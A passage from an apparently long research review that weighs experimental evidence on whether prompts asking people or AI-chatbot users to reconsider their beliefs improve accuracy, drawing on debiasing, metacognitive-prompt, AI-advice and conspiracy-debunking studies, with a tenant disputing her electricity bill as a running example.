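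Participants believed fewer false headlines on the second look, and about as many true ones. The coefficients in the statistical model are consistent with a fall of about a third in the odds of believing a false headline and almost no change for a true one. Bago and colleagues also tested a rival theory, that people use extra thinking to defend their political side, and found no sign of it. People rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate, but to the same degree on both looks.

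The first answers had a lasting effect, however. In a preliminary experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people who had answered in a hurry and then reconsidered were still worse at telling true from false than people who had answered once without hurrying. The model's coefficient for this difference fell from 0.61 before they reconsidered to 0.23 afterwards, so reconsidering closed only about three fifths of the gap. The same happened with political headlines that people found unwelcome, but not with welcome ones. Slowing users down before they commit themselves may therefore be better than asking them to reconsider afterwards.

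The researchers also deliberately made the initial answers worse, so the experiment shows that thinking is better than not thinking. It doesn't show that thinking again helps someone who has already thought. People scrolling past headlines may well not have thought about them, and researchers have since tried accuracy prompts on social media. The tenant has already spent a dozen messages on her bill, so the result may not apply to her.

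### Asking for too many counterarguments

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that considering many alternatives can be worse than considering a few. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable all along. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed ways the war could have gone otherwise, and estimated how likely they would have thought the stated outcome was if they hadn't known it. The second of the two experiments had 79 participants, in groups of about 20.

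| Group | Mean probability of the stated outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed no alternatives | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

The students who listed the most ways the Gurkhas could have won were the most convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. The proposed explanation is that they took the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as a sign that there weren't many. Students asked to list ten managed nearly nine on average, but rated the difficulty at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those who listed two. The harder students found the task, the higher the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with a correlation of 0.78. The first experiment, with 56 students, had produced the same pattern.

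The gap between 54% and 58% was not statistically significant, so there is much better evidence that ten alternatives do harm than that two help. The result is a weak basis for a prompt that asks for two counterarguments.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports two further studies in which participants listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 backfired again, but the trend reversed when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that people who listed many reasons for the known outcome came to think it less likely. By that logic, asking the tenant for ten reasons to believe that her meter is faulty might shake her confidence more than asking for ten reasons to doubt it.

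Unlike a printed questionnaire, an assistant could mention that most people struggle to think of explanations for a high bill because they know little about billing. It could also supply alternative explanations itself. That would spare the user the difficulty, but she would then be evaluating the assistant's arguments instead of producing her own.

### Asking for a confidence rating

Asking people for a rating sometimes changes how they perform, an effect known as reactivity, even though the request contains no argument and takes a few seconds to answer. Psychologists long treated such ratings as a neutral measuring tool.

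Asking people to rate their confidence as they work has improved reasoning in some studies and worsened it in others. Business managers who gave ratings while solving Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses visual patterns, did worse than managers who gave none, especially on the difficult items. University students working on a version of the same test did better with ratings than without. A further experiment, with older adults, suggests one reason for the difference. Ratings helped people who had started out confident in their reasoning and hurt those who had started out unsure, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Perhaps rating each answer reassures people who think they are doing well and unsettles those who think they are doing badly.

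In simpler tasks, such as judging what is on a screen, ratings tend to slow people down. Some experiments have found that people also make fewer mistakes, but an early one with 28 participants found no significant change in accuracy. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies in which people judge how well they have learned something, concludes that making the judgement can alter what they remember. It also reports signs that journals favour studies in which the judgements improve memory.

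A rating prompt could therefore affect a user's thinking even though it contains no information about the subject. The older adults' results are mildly encouraging, since prompts are mainly meant for confident users. But these experiments tested only how people solve new puzzles, which is different from giving up a belief they have already defended.

*Think twice* comes closer to reassessment. In its two online experiments, participants made a visual judgement, rated their confidence, and then reconsidered the rating. This improved their metacognition, so their confidence became a better guide to whether they had been right. A user might also benefit from reconsidering how sure she is, even if she keeps the belief. However, visual judgements are very different from beliefs about electricity bills, and a person who has just glanced at an image has no argument to defend.

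### Prompts in digital learning

The largest body of research on prompts comes from education. Computer-based courses often display metacognitive prompts, which ask learners to plan their work or check whether they have understood it. *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance* (Guo, 2021) combined the results of studies in computer-based settings. The prompts improved performance by 0.45 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.65. An effect of that size would move a learner from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. The prompts also improved self-regulation by 0.38 standard deviations, meaning that learners planned and monitored their studying better.

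Neither outcome measures the accuracy of beliefs that people already hold. A student can score higher because a prompt made her reread a page, without having dropped any false beliefs. Guo's results make it plausible that short questions on a screen can change how people think, but they can't be used to estimate how often people correct a false belief or abandon a true one when asked to think again. Researchers have since tried similar cues in AI search.

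Thomann and Deutscher (2025) looked at a wider range of prompts, including hints and feedback as well as metacognitive questions. They found an average improvement in learning of 0.39 standard deviations across 68 experiments, according to *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich. The improvement fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

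The University of Göttingen's *Scaffolding through prompts in digital learning* found that prompts responding to something the learner had done worked better than prompts at fixed points. This is its most relevant finding for AI assistants, and it fits the theoretical case for triggered prompts over scheduled ones. The match is loose, though, because the responsive category includes help that learners requested by clicking a button. The two kinds of prompt also appeared mostly in different experiments, with different learners and subjects, so timing may not fully explain the difference. Personalised prompts did particularly well, with nearly twice the average effect.

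The benefit also varied by group. It was 0.41 standard deviations for high school students, 0.32 for university students and 0.07 for working adults. Many users of AI assistants are working adults, so a prompt designed for a classroom might barely help them.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Janssen examined attempts to improve calibration, or how accurately people judge their own performance on problems. The recommended approaches include giving people an external standard to compare their work with, which fits the theoretical prediction that new information has more effect than a bare request to reconsider. Changing when people made their judgements reduced accuracy. This is a reason not to assume that a well-timed question is enough, although the finding concerns the timing of judgements about set problems, not of prompts to reconsider beliefs. Effects were larger in laboratories than in classrooms.

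### From a questionnaire to a conversation

An assistant's users would receive these requests under quite different conditions. The Basel students had agreed to take part, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning an iPod. They also had no reason to take the instruction personally, because everyone had to assume that their first guess was wrong, whether it was or not. If an assistant gave the tenant the same instruction, she might think it was aimed at her in particular. Experiments in which participants expect the request as part of the task can't measure how she would react.

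She also has more invested in her belief than the participants had in the date of a historical event, and the assistant that now invites her to doubt the story helped her build it. In most of these experiments, people judged material they had just seen, and the source of the instruction had not previously agreed with them.

Most of the experiments also asked people to reconsider each answer only once, in a single session. That makes them a poor guide to habituation, since a person who considers the opposite carefully the first time may type anything by the tenth. A study that ends after an hour also will not usually show whether people return to a mistaken belief the week after correcting it.

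The best of these studies use questions with known answers, so their evidence on accuracy covers only dates, exam questions, headlines and puzzles. When a question has no known answer, such as whether to leave a job, researchers can at most measure bias, as Lord and colleagues did.

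## Experiments in which an AI asks questions about a claim or an answer

In experiments with AI advice, unlike in most of the laboratory studies, the AI has often just given its own answer. Researchers therefore often measure overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

### Two early results

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than the simpler remedy of explaining the AI's recommendation. However, people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less. The forcing functions also gave more benefit to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Such people may already be the most likely to question an answer, in which case forcing functions are less effective for the people who most need them.

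In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a system that predicted how a person would probably answer and then explained how the AI's reasoning differed. Compared with ordinary one-sided explanations, these explanations improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

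In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested a system that turned explanations about whether a statement was logically sound into questions. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking Is Not Writing* that participants in that study spotted logically flawed statements more accurately with the questions than with direct explanations. Designers of Socratic chatbots, which guide users by questioning them, still cite this result as a reason to ask questions instead of giving explanations.

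### Eight styles of advice about factual claims

A larger comparison of styles gave a much less encouraging result for questions. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 claims in about an hour. For each claim, participants chose true or false and rated themselves unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. They could then submit that answer or request advice, and they requested advice 77% of the time. After seeing it, they could change both their answer and their confidence rating.

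The advice came in eight styles, each covering five of the claims. For the direct style, the researchers condensed the Wikipedia passage that settled a claim into a sentence. For the other seven, they rewrote the passage by hand.

| Style | What the advice did | Gain in accuracy, where the text gives it (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct information | Stated the deciding fact | – | < 0.001 |
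| Step-by-step explanation | Reasoned from the facts to a conclusion | 21.6 | < 0.001 |
| Absurd additions | Mixed the fact with obvious nonsense | 17.7 | < 0.001 |
| Missing detail | Left out or distorted the deciding detail | 13.2 | < 0.01 |
| Misleading framing | Suggested a plausible but wrong reading | – | < 0.05 |
| Competing interpretations | Asked about other ways to read the fact | – | 0.064 |
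| Distracting context | Surrounded the fact with tangents | 10.3 | 0.088 |
| Socratic questions | Asked about a gap in the evidence | – | 0.57 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but the Socratic questions produced no improvement. People spent 18.3 seconds longer on a claim with Socratic questions than with direct information. They also revised their answers least often after Socratic questions, 63% of the time compared with 80% after direct information.

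The direction of those revisions matters more than their number. Sabouri and colleagues report the net share that moved towards the correct answer, which was 55.8% for direct information and 6.7% for Socratic questions. (One sentence in the paper describes the 6.7% as movement towards wrong answers, but the chart's caption defines it as net movement towards right ones.) If every revision went one way or the other, about 78 in 100 moved towards the truth after direct information and 22 moved away from it. After a Socratic question, the split was about 53 to 47, so the revisions away from the truth almost cancelled out those towards it.

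Confidence rose under all eight styles, including the ones that didn't improve accuracy. A designer who adds a Socratic question to curb overconfidence could therefore end up with users who are more confident but no more accurate. The experiment can't show that the questions caused this rise, because it had no group that looked at the claims again without advice.

Two of the paper's examples show how the styles differed. One claim stated that Phil Knight created the company ASICS. Knight co-founded Nike, and the Socratic advice was to ask how Nike and ASICS were connected. A reader who doesn't know the connection can't get much further with that question. Another claim stated that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete. The step-by-step advice explained that the wall had to withstand swords and spears, so it didn't need the strength of concrete, and that builders of the time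 mostly used stone or packed earth. A reader can check whether each step of this argument makes sense, but the argument also gives her the answer.

### What participants preferred

When participants ranked the styles at the end, their clear favourite was distracting context, which they described as quick and uncomplicated but which had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. Competing interpretations and misleading framing came last. Socratic questions ranked in the middle, level with direct information and step-by-step explanation, so participants overall disliked them less than some comments suggest. One participant, for example, wanted an adviser that answered the question without asking any of its own.

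Another participant who saw the competing interpretations found that the advice gave a correct statement and then asked questions that cast doubt on it. This person eventually stopped reading the questions, a small example of habituation. A different participant disliked the same style but believed it had led to more correct answers. What people enjoy can differ from what helps them, as it also does when people prefer an agreeable chatbot.

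### How far to trust the comparison

The small number of claims is the most serious problem. Each style appeared with the same five claims for every participant, so a difference between two styles could just be a difference between two sets of claims. Having 98 participants makes the estimates for those claims more precise, but provides little evidence of how a style would work on other claims.

Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, better than participants' average before advice. Anything that made people more suspicious could raise their score without helping them tell true from false. This may explain the odd finding that nonsense and missing details improved accuracy. It could also have affected the Socratic result, because doubt would have lowered accuracy if that style's five claims were mostly true. Sabouri and colleagues recommend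 that future studies balance true and false claims and report results for each separately.

The paper is inconsistent about which style helped most. In the results, step-by-step explanation produced the largest gain, at 21.6 points, and part of the discussion is consistent with this. But according to the passage on preferences, direct information produced the largest gain, and the text gives no figure for it. Both styles did well, but it is uncertain which did better.

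Finally, participants asked for the advice, so none of it was strictly a reassessment prompt. A person who asks for help and gets a question may feel brushed off. This experiment doesn't show whether she would find the same question more welcome or more irritating if it came before she had asked for anything.

### Why questions helped in one experiment and not the other

Danry and colleagues' questions worked better than explanations, while Sabouri and colleagues' questions did not help. This may be because the questions contained different amounts of information. Danry and colleagues turned explanations into questions, so the questions still gave participants the substance of the explanations. Sabouri and colleagues' question about Nike and ASICS hinted at the deciding fact without stating it.

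The tasks also differed. A careful reader can find a logical flaw in a statement without knowing anything else, but can't work out who founded ASICS by careful reading alone. A third explanation, then, is that people benefit only from questions they can answer. Sabouri and colleagues favour a similar explanation, attributing the small number of changed answers to participants' inability to answer the questions they were asked.

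The two experiments can't separate these explanations, because all three would make the questions work better in one experiment than in the other. The competing interpretations style, which gave people a relevant fact and then asked questions about it, offers a little more evidence. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, for instance, it asked whether his birthplace, Narrows, was part of Atlanta or a separate town. The gain fell just short of statistical significance, and participants rated the style the hardest to use. Supplying information may therefore not be enough if the user can't resolve the question that follows.

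By contrast, Enke's hint about the hidden numbers gave no new evidence, but it worked on a problem that participants could solve with what they had. Together, these results suggest that a question has to be answerable to help. Including the missing fact can make a question answerable, and so can choosing a problem of logic. The tenant could answer "How many days does each bill cover?" by looking at the bills, but she couldn't answer "How often do new smart meters misread?"

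### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question more directly, in AI-assisted writing. They asked 214 people to review AI drafts for five tasks, including analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

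Participants rated how ready the work was, completed an exercise, rated it again and wrote feedback. The exercise depended on their group.

| Group | Participants | What they had to do before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
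| Both | 59 | Complete the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise |

The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison shows only that the assumptions exercise worked better than the what-if exercise, not that either worked better than clicking a button. The assumptions group was more likely than the control group to change its rating of the work, but that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' traits and the repeated tasks.

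In the plain figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but in the adjusted model its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The model also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the plain figures show them doing worse. One possible explanation is that the model predicted inaccurate feedback and the researchers took it to predict accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted result would be the study's best evidence that the assumptions exercise is better than no exercise; otherwise, it would be evidence that the exercise does harm. Readers can't rely on the result for either conclusion until someone checks how the outcome was coded.

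The difference in results between the two exercises fits the idea that a good question gives people something specific to consider. For the assumptions exercise, GPT-4o wrote an assumption behind each step and a decoy, and participants could choose between them or write their own. The what-if exercise used a fixed template, and participants had to imagine the consequences unaided. An assistant could adapt the assumptions exercise, which was more successful, for the tenant by asking, "This comparison assumes that both bills cover the same number of days. Do they?"

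Participants rated the combination of the two exercises as more helpful than either one alone, although it did not measurably improve their reviews. The combination was also more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise. One preferred no exercise and said that the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

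### Confidence and understanding

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied how people judge their own knowledge, which is different from reviewing an AI's draft. They compared how well people think they understand something with how well they actually understand it. The 85 participants, mostly university students, used a chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle involving coins and a balance scale. They then rated their own understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers.

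One group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that explained something and then asked them to explain it back. The third group could respond to counterarguments and to questions about plausible mistakes. The fourth used a chatbot that withheld the solution and guided them towards the next step.

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On a common scale of 0 to 100, the ordinary group's self-rating exceeded its score by about 28 points, and the explaining group's by about 4. Self-ratings and scores measure different things, so these gaps are only a rough guide to calibration. They do suggest that asking people to explain an idea may show them what they haven't grasped, while a question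 such as "Are you sure?" may not.

The evidence that participants learned more is weaker than it looks from the averages. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the guided group's graded understanding was significantly better than the ordinary group's, and only on the puzzle, where the difference was large (1.14 standard deviations, p = 0.002). Explaining back didn't lead to significantly better understanding on either task. The three experimental chatbots also gave shorter replies and offered summaries and quizzes that the ordinary one lacked, so any difference can't be attributed to the questioning alone.

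People also ignored many of the questions when they could. In the counterargument group, participants saw about 2.5 short quizzes per task and answered about 0.8. Eleftheriou and colleagues suggest that this freedom kept frustration low, but it also let people skip the thinking the chatbot was meant to provoke. In the explaining group, some participants mistook the request to explain for part of the chatbot's answer and did not realise they were supposed to respond. Users could easily make the same mistake with a reassessment prompt at the end of a long reply.

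Better discussion does not guarantee a better result either. Favero and colleagues compared a Socratic chatbot with an ordinary tutoring chatbot in a study of 65 pupils at four Swiss secondary schools. Each pupil wrote an essay alone, then revised it while talking to one of the chatbots. Both chatbots used the same language model and were instructed not to supply answers or essay text. The Socratic one analysed the essay for weaknesses and based its questions on them.

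Pupils using the Socratic chatbot devoted 56% of their messages to ideas and arguments, compared with 44% for pupils using an ordinary chatbot. But about the same proportion of each group improved their essay scores (12 of 30 with the Socratic chatbot and 13 of 32 with the ordinary one). Three pupils in the ordinary group and none in the Socratic group ended up with worse essays. Well-aimed questions might prevent bad changes, but three cases are too few to tell. The two teachers who marked the essays agreed only moderately, so the study could also have missed a small benefit. Among pupils using the Socratic chatbot, those who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49). A prompt to reassess a belief might similarly follow its question with something the user can do, such as checking the dates in a letter before sending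 it.

### People who state their reasoning

If questions help by getting people to put their thoughts into words, people who do this without being asked should also do better. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with board games. Participants finished a game with a chat assistant available and then played similar positions alone. The assistant would give the best next move to anyone who asked.

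The researchers counted how many of each person's messages voiced a thought, such as which square looked promising and why, and how many only asked for a move. In the main study, 111 people played Othello, a game won by finishing with the most discs on the board. People who thought aloud more tended to finish with more discs when they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for more moves tended to finish with fewer (−0.22). People who asked for more moves did better while the assistant was available (0.375). An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four found the same link between thinking aloud and later play.

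Another 100 people played Othello without an assistant throughout. When everyone played alone, those who had used the assistant were on average no better than those who hadn't, but they rated their success higher. However, people who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with about 1.8 more discs per game than the group that never had an assistant.

This doesn't show that asking people to state their reasoning would improve their play. Participants chose how to talk to the assistant, and people who already study a board closely may be more inclined both to describe it and to learn from it. The association remained after Li and colleagues adjusted for self-rated skill, the quality of each player's first unaided move, and the player's confidence in that move. But those measures barely predicted performance even among people who never used the assistant, so adjusting for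 them can't rule out differences in ability or attention. People may also explain their reasoning half-heartedly if they do it only because a message told them to.

The transcripts do suggest one way such a request could help. A player explained that she was considering a particular square because it would gain the most pieces, and added that her opponent couldn't take the corner next to it. Her explanation showed the assistant that she had overlooked diagonal moves, and it corrected her. If she had only asked for the best move, the assistant would not have seen her mistake. The researchers also reworded real messages and replayed them to four different models. Rewording a message as a request for the next move made the models more likely to answer directly, and rewording it as a question about the previous move made them more likely to describe the board. This was a true experiment, but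 it measured only the models' next replies, not what anyone learned from them.

A question can therefore be useful even when the user can't find her own mistake, because her answer may let the assistant find it. If the assistant asked the tenant how she had compared her two bills, she might say she had compared this month's charge with last month's. The assistant would then have a reason to check whether each bill covered one month.

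## Experiments with scheduled cues, reflection tasks and standing warnings

In most experiments so far, the AI asked about a claim, draft or exercise that the researchers had chosen. Other studies come closer to the proposal. Some showed people unrequested cues while they explored a topic with an AI, others had people reexamine beliefs they already held, and one kept a warning on screen above a flattering chatbot. None of them tested the whole proposal, which would mean prompting people to reassess beliefs they had formed with an AI and then checking what happened to both the true and the false ones.

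### Cues during an AI search

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) gave 40 university students up to 25 minutes to research how advances in AI are affecting education. All the students used the AI search tool Perplexity and took notes as if for an essay. Half of them also saw short questions beside their notes. A researcher watching each student's screen over Zoom sent these questions by hand, though they were presented as system-generated.

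The researcher sent the student cues according to written rules, leaving at least two to three minutes between them. The researcher first invited her to think about what she wanted from the answers, then, after an answer appeared, asked how closely it matched her expectations. If she stopped typing and scrolling, the researcher could ask whether anything was unclear. If her searches and notes stayed on one side of the topic, the researcher could ask, "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" The final cue was a request for a summary.

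Students with cues searched for 4.9 distinct topics on average, compared with 2.6 for students without them (p = 0.006). Of those with cues, 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50% of the others (p = 0.047). Six of the 20 students without cues stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 with cues. One student said the question about missing perspectives made them realise that their notes covered only benefits, because Perplexity had mentioned only benefits. The student then asked for the drawbacks. The question is much like Enke's hint about hidden numbers, except that nobody had to know what was missing in order to write it.

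There is less evidence that the cues affected beliefs. Students rated whether their note-taking tool had helped them identify misconceptions and whether it had challenged strong beliefs. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups, but with 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some students who were confident in their own thinking did not find the cues very useful.

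Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCues*, replaced the researcher with software. MetaCues shows an opening cue at the start and another after the first query. The rest follow a clock:

| Time since the start | What the cue encourages |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Checking the sources behind the AI's answers |
| 5.5 minutes | Adding one's own thoughts to the notes |
| 8 minutes | Asking follow-up questions |
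| 10.5 minutes | Looking for missing perspectives |
| Every 2.5 minutes after that | The same four, in the same order |

Someone who used the full 25 minutes would receive about nine of these timed cues. When one is due, the software waits until the user has been idle for three seconds, but shows the cue after a minute if no such pause occurs. The schedule is fixed, but the wording depends on what the user has done so far. For three of the four cues, the software either suggests an activity or praises the user for already doing it.

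Automation changed the timing of the cues, which may matter. In the earlier study, the researcher sent the cue about missing perspectives when a student's work looked one-sided, and students rated that cue the most helpful. MetaCues sends it at 10.5 minutes, however balanced the search has been. The three-second rule is also open to question. In the earlier study, students most often failed to remember the cues that the researcher had sent during pauses. Singh and colleagues suggested that students might have been deep in thought at those moments. A pause in typing may therefore not mean that a person is free to read a message.

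Some of the experiment's 146 participants researched whether to ban social media for under-16s, and the others researched whether to let students listen to music during exams. On the music topic, participants given cues asked a wider range of questions, as measured by how much their queries differed in meaning (0.40 standard deviations, p = 0.045). On the social media topic, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations and not significant. Participants knew less about the music topic, and it was less controversial, so cues may have more influence on people whose views are less settled. But the experiment did not establish that the effects on the two topics differed. Cues did not significantly increase how many queries participants made or how many sources they opened on either topic.

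People with cues were more confident in the opinion they reached (p = 0.035), and confidence also rose after Sabouri and colleagues' Socratic questions. The paper gives no averages, but its test statistic implies a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. People with cues may have been more confident because they had looked into the topic more thoroughly, which would justify their confidence, or because the software kept praising them with messages such as "Great job engaging with the sources!" The difference in confidence did not detectably depend on the topic, although only the music group had clearly searched more widely.

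It is unknown whether the confidence was warranted. Singh and colleagues also tested what participants had learned but left those results for later work, and no follow-up appears to have reported them by December 2026. Even good test scores would only partly justify the confidence, because there is no agreed answer on whether to ban social media for teenagers.

### Feedback after every exercise

In a larger experiment, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026, *Designing Against Deskilling*) had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. During practice, most could consult an AI assistant that gave the full answer only if asked. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time.

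These messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). Among people who had just requested one answer, 56% of those who saw the messages requested the next one too, compared with 70% of those who did not. Test scores also rose, from 62% to 67% among people who had no other intervention. A separate scheme that awarded fewer points for answers obtained from the assistant improved neither outcome. The evidence for the messages is fairly thin. Both effects were statistically significant in the planned one-sided tests (p = 0.026 and 0.030) but would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided tests.

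The messages did not detectably improve calibration. People who received them were no better at predicting their scores, and their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Regular messages can apparently change how people work without changing how well they judge what they know. Unlike a bare "Are you sure?", these messages also gave participants information about their own behaviour.

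### Reflecting on a conspiracy theory

In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) asked people to reconsider something they already believed, whereas search cues and practice feedback concern how people work. A street epistemologist asks people how they came to hold a belief and how reliable their reasons are, without arguing against the belief.

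Three quarters of the final sample of 2,036 US adults were assigned to rate seven conspiracy theories from 0 (total disagreement) to 10 (full agreement). For each person who rated at least one theory 6 or higher, the researchers selected the theory rated closest to 8 and assigned one of three tasks: listing reasons for the belief, listing reservations about it, or spending about five minutes with Chip, a chatbot running on GPT-4. According to Meyer and colleagues' *Respondent instructions/prompts for each condition* (2024), participants were told in advance that Chip would only ask questions, not state facts or opinions. The remaining quarter listed their reservations about an ordinary statement about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

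Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly, so writing reflections in a text box worked about as well as talking to the chatbot. The drops were small. Meyer and colleagues' *Regression results from Figure 1* (2024) reports a model covering 1,236 people. With typical values for age, education and the other controls, the model implies a drop of about 0.4 points for the chatbot, listed-reasons and food-statement groups, and 0.6 or 0.7 points for the listed-reservations group.

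Some of this change may have nothing to do with reflection. The researchers selected beliefs that people had rated highly, and high ratings tend to come down a little the second time. No group simply rated its belief twice, so the study can't show how much of the change this explains. People who listed only reasons in favour of a theory also came to believe it less, which is suspicious. Perhaps they discovered that their reasons were weaker than they had thought, but a drift back towards the middle of the scale would look the same.

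People who said it was extremely important for their view to be accurate did not change significantly, and neither did those most inclined to see conspiracies in general. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people in the first group were really reporting how sure they were of being right. If so, reflection had the least effect on the most confident believers.

### Why these studies can't show the loss rate

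If an experiment enrols people only for holding beliefs that the researchers presume are false, it can measure how often people correct false beliefs (the correction rate) but not how often they abandon true ones (the loss rate).

In Meyer and colleagues' study, the food group became less convinced of ordinary statements about food by about as much as other participants did of conspiracy theories, and the researchers warn that reflection could weaken true beliefs too. The study didn't measure how often people lose true beliefs, because the researchers didn't sort the food statements into true and false, and a slightly lower rating is not an abandoned belief. But if a prompt did remove true and false beliefs at equal rates, the threshold *s*/(*c* + *s*) would be one half, so prompting would help only if most of the beliefs in question were false. For a typical user of a fairly accurate assistant,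 that would rule out routine prompts to reflect.

### Dialogues that supply evidence

Chip withheld facts, but in the best-known chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI supplied them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a theory they believed and why they believed it, then discuss it with an AI that answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, which is a lot for this kind of belief. To find out why, the same researchers repeated the procedure in *Just the Facts* (2026), removing one part at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

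| What people received | Average fall in belief, from 0 to 100 | Believers who ended up on the "false" side |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: evidence in a dialogue | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Experiment 1: persuasion without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Experiment 2: evidence in a dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Experiment 2: evidence in one tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Experiment 2: dialogue about something else | 1.4 | 1.5% |

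Facts and reasoning accounted for most of the effect. Participants changed their minds about as much when the researchers told them the AI would try to persuade them, presented the chat as a debate, or had the AI write roughly half as much. These comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so smaller differences remain possible. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes related research in which the change didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

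The single message matters most for the design of prompts. It retained an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%, so an assistant might achieve most of the effect with one message that addresses the user's own reasons, without starting a debate. The share of people who crossed the midpoint is close to a correction rate. On that measure, one message corrected about one in six false beliefs, and a dialogue in the same experiment corrected almost one in four.

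The 2026 experiments also provide a check on Meyer and colleagues' result. One group rated its belief before setting out the evidence for it, and the others rated theirs afterwards. The average rating was 82.5 in the first group and 80.5 in the comparison group, a difference that was not significant. Writing down one's reasons therefore seems to weaken a belief only slightly, if at all.

Facts that aren't tailored to the person may do little to change beliefs. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). A dialogue with a language model reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than a chat about something unrelated,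 and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts. The list therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat.

Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied less on facts and more on open questions and reminders of how much was uncertain. Pointing out a lack of evidence is itself an argument, so this is consistent with the finding that persuasion without facts works poorly. It also suggests that prompts may be useful when nobody knows the answer. Soon after a shooting, high confidence in any detailed theory is hard to justify, so lowering it can improve calibration even before the truth comes out.

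Effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after discussing the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had received the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church, although belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower.

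All these debunking experiments have the same gap as Meyer and colleagues' conspiracy groups, because the AI argued only against beliefs the researchers considered doubtful. The same method can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so a prompt that presents evidence is only as good as the judgement about which side to argue. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it.

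### A month with and without help

One experiment does report what happened to right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with an AI for up to nine rounds, judged it again, and finally judged new items alone.

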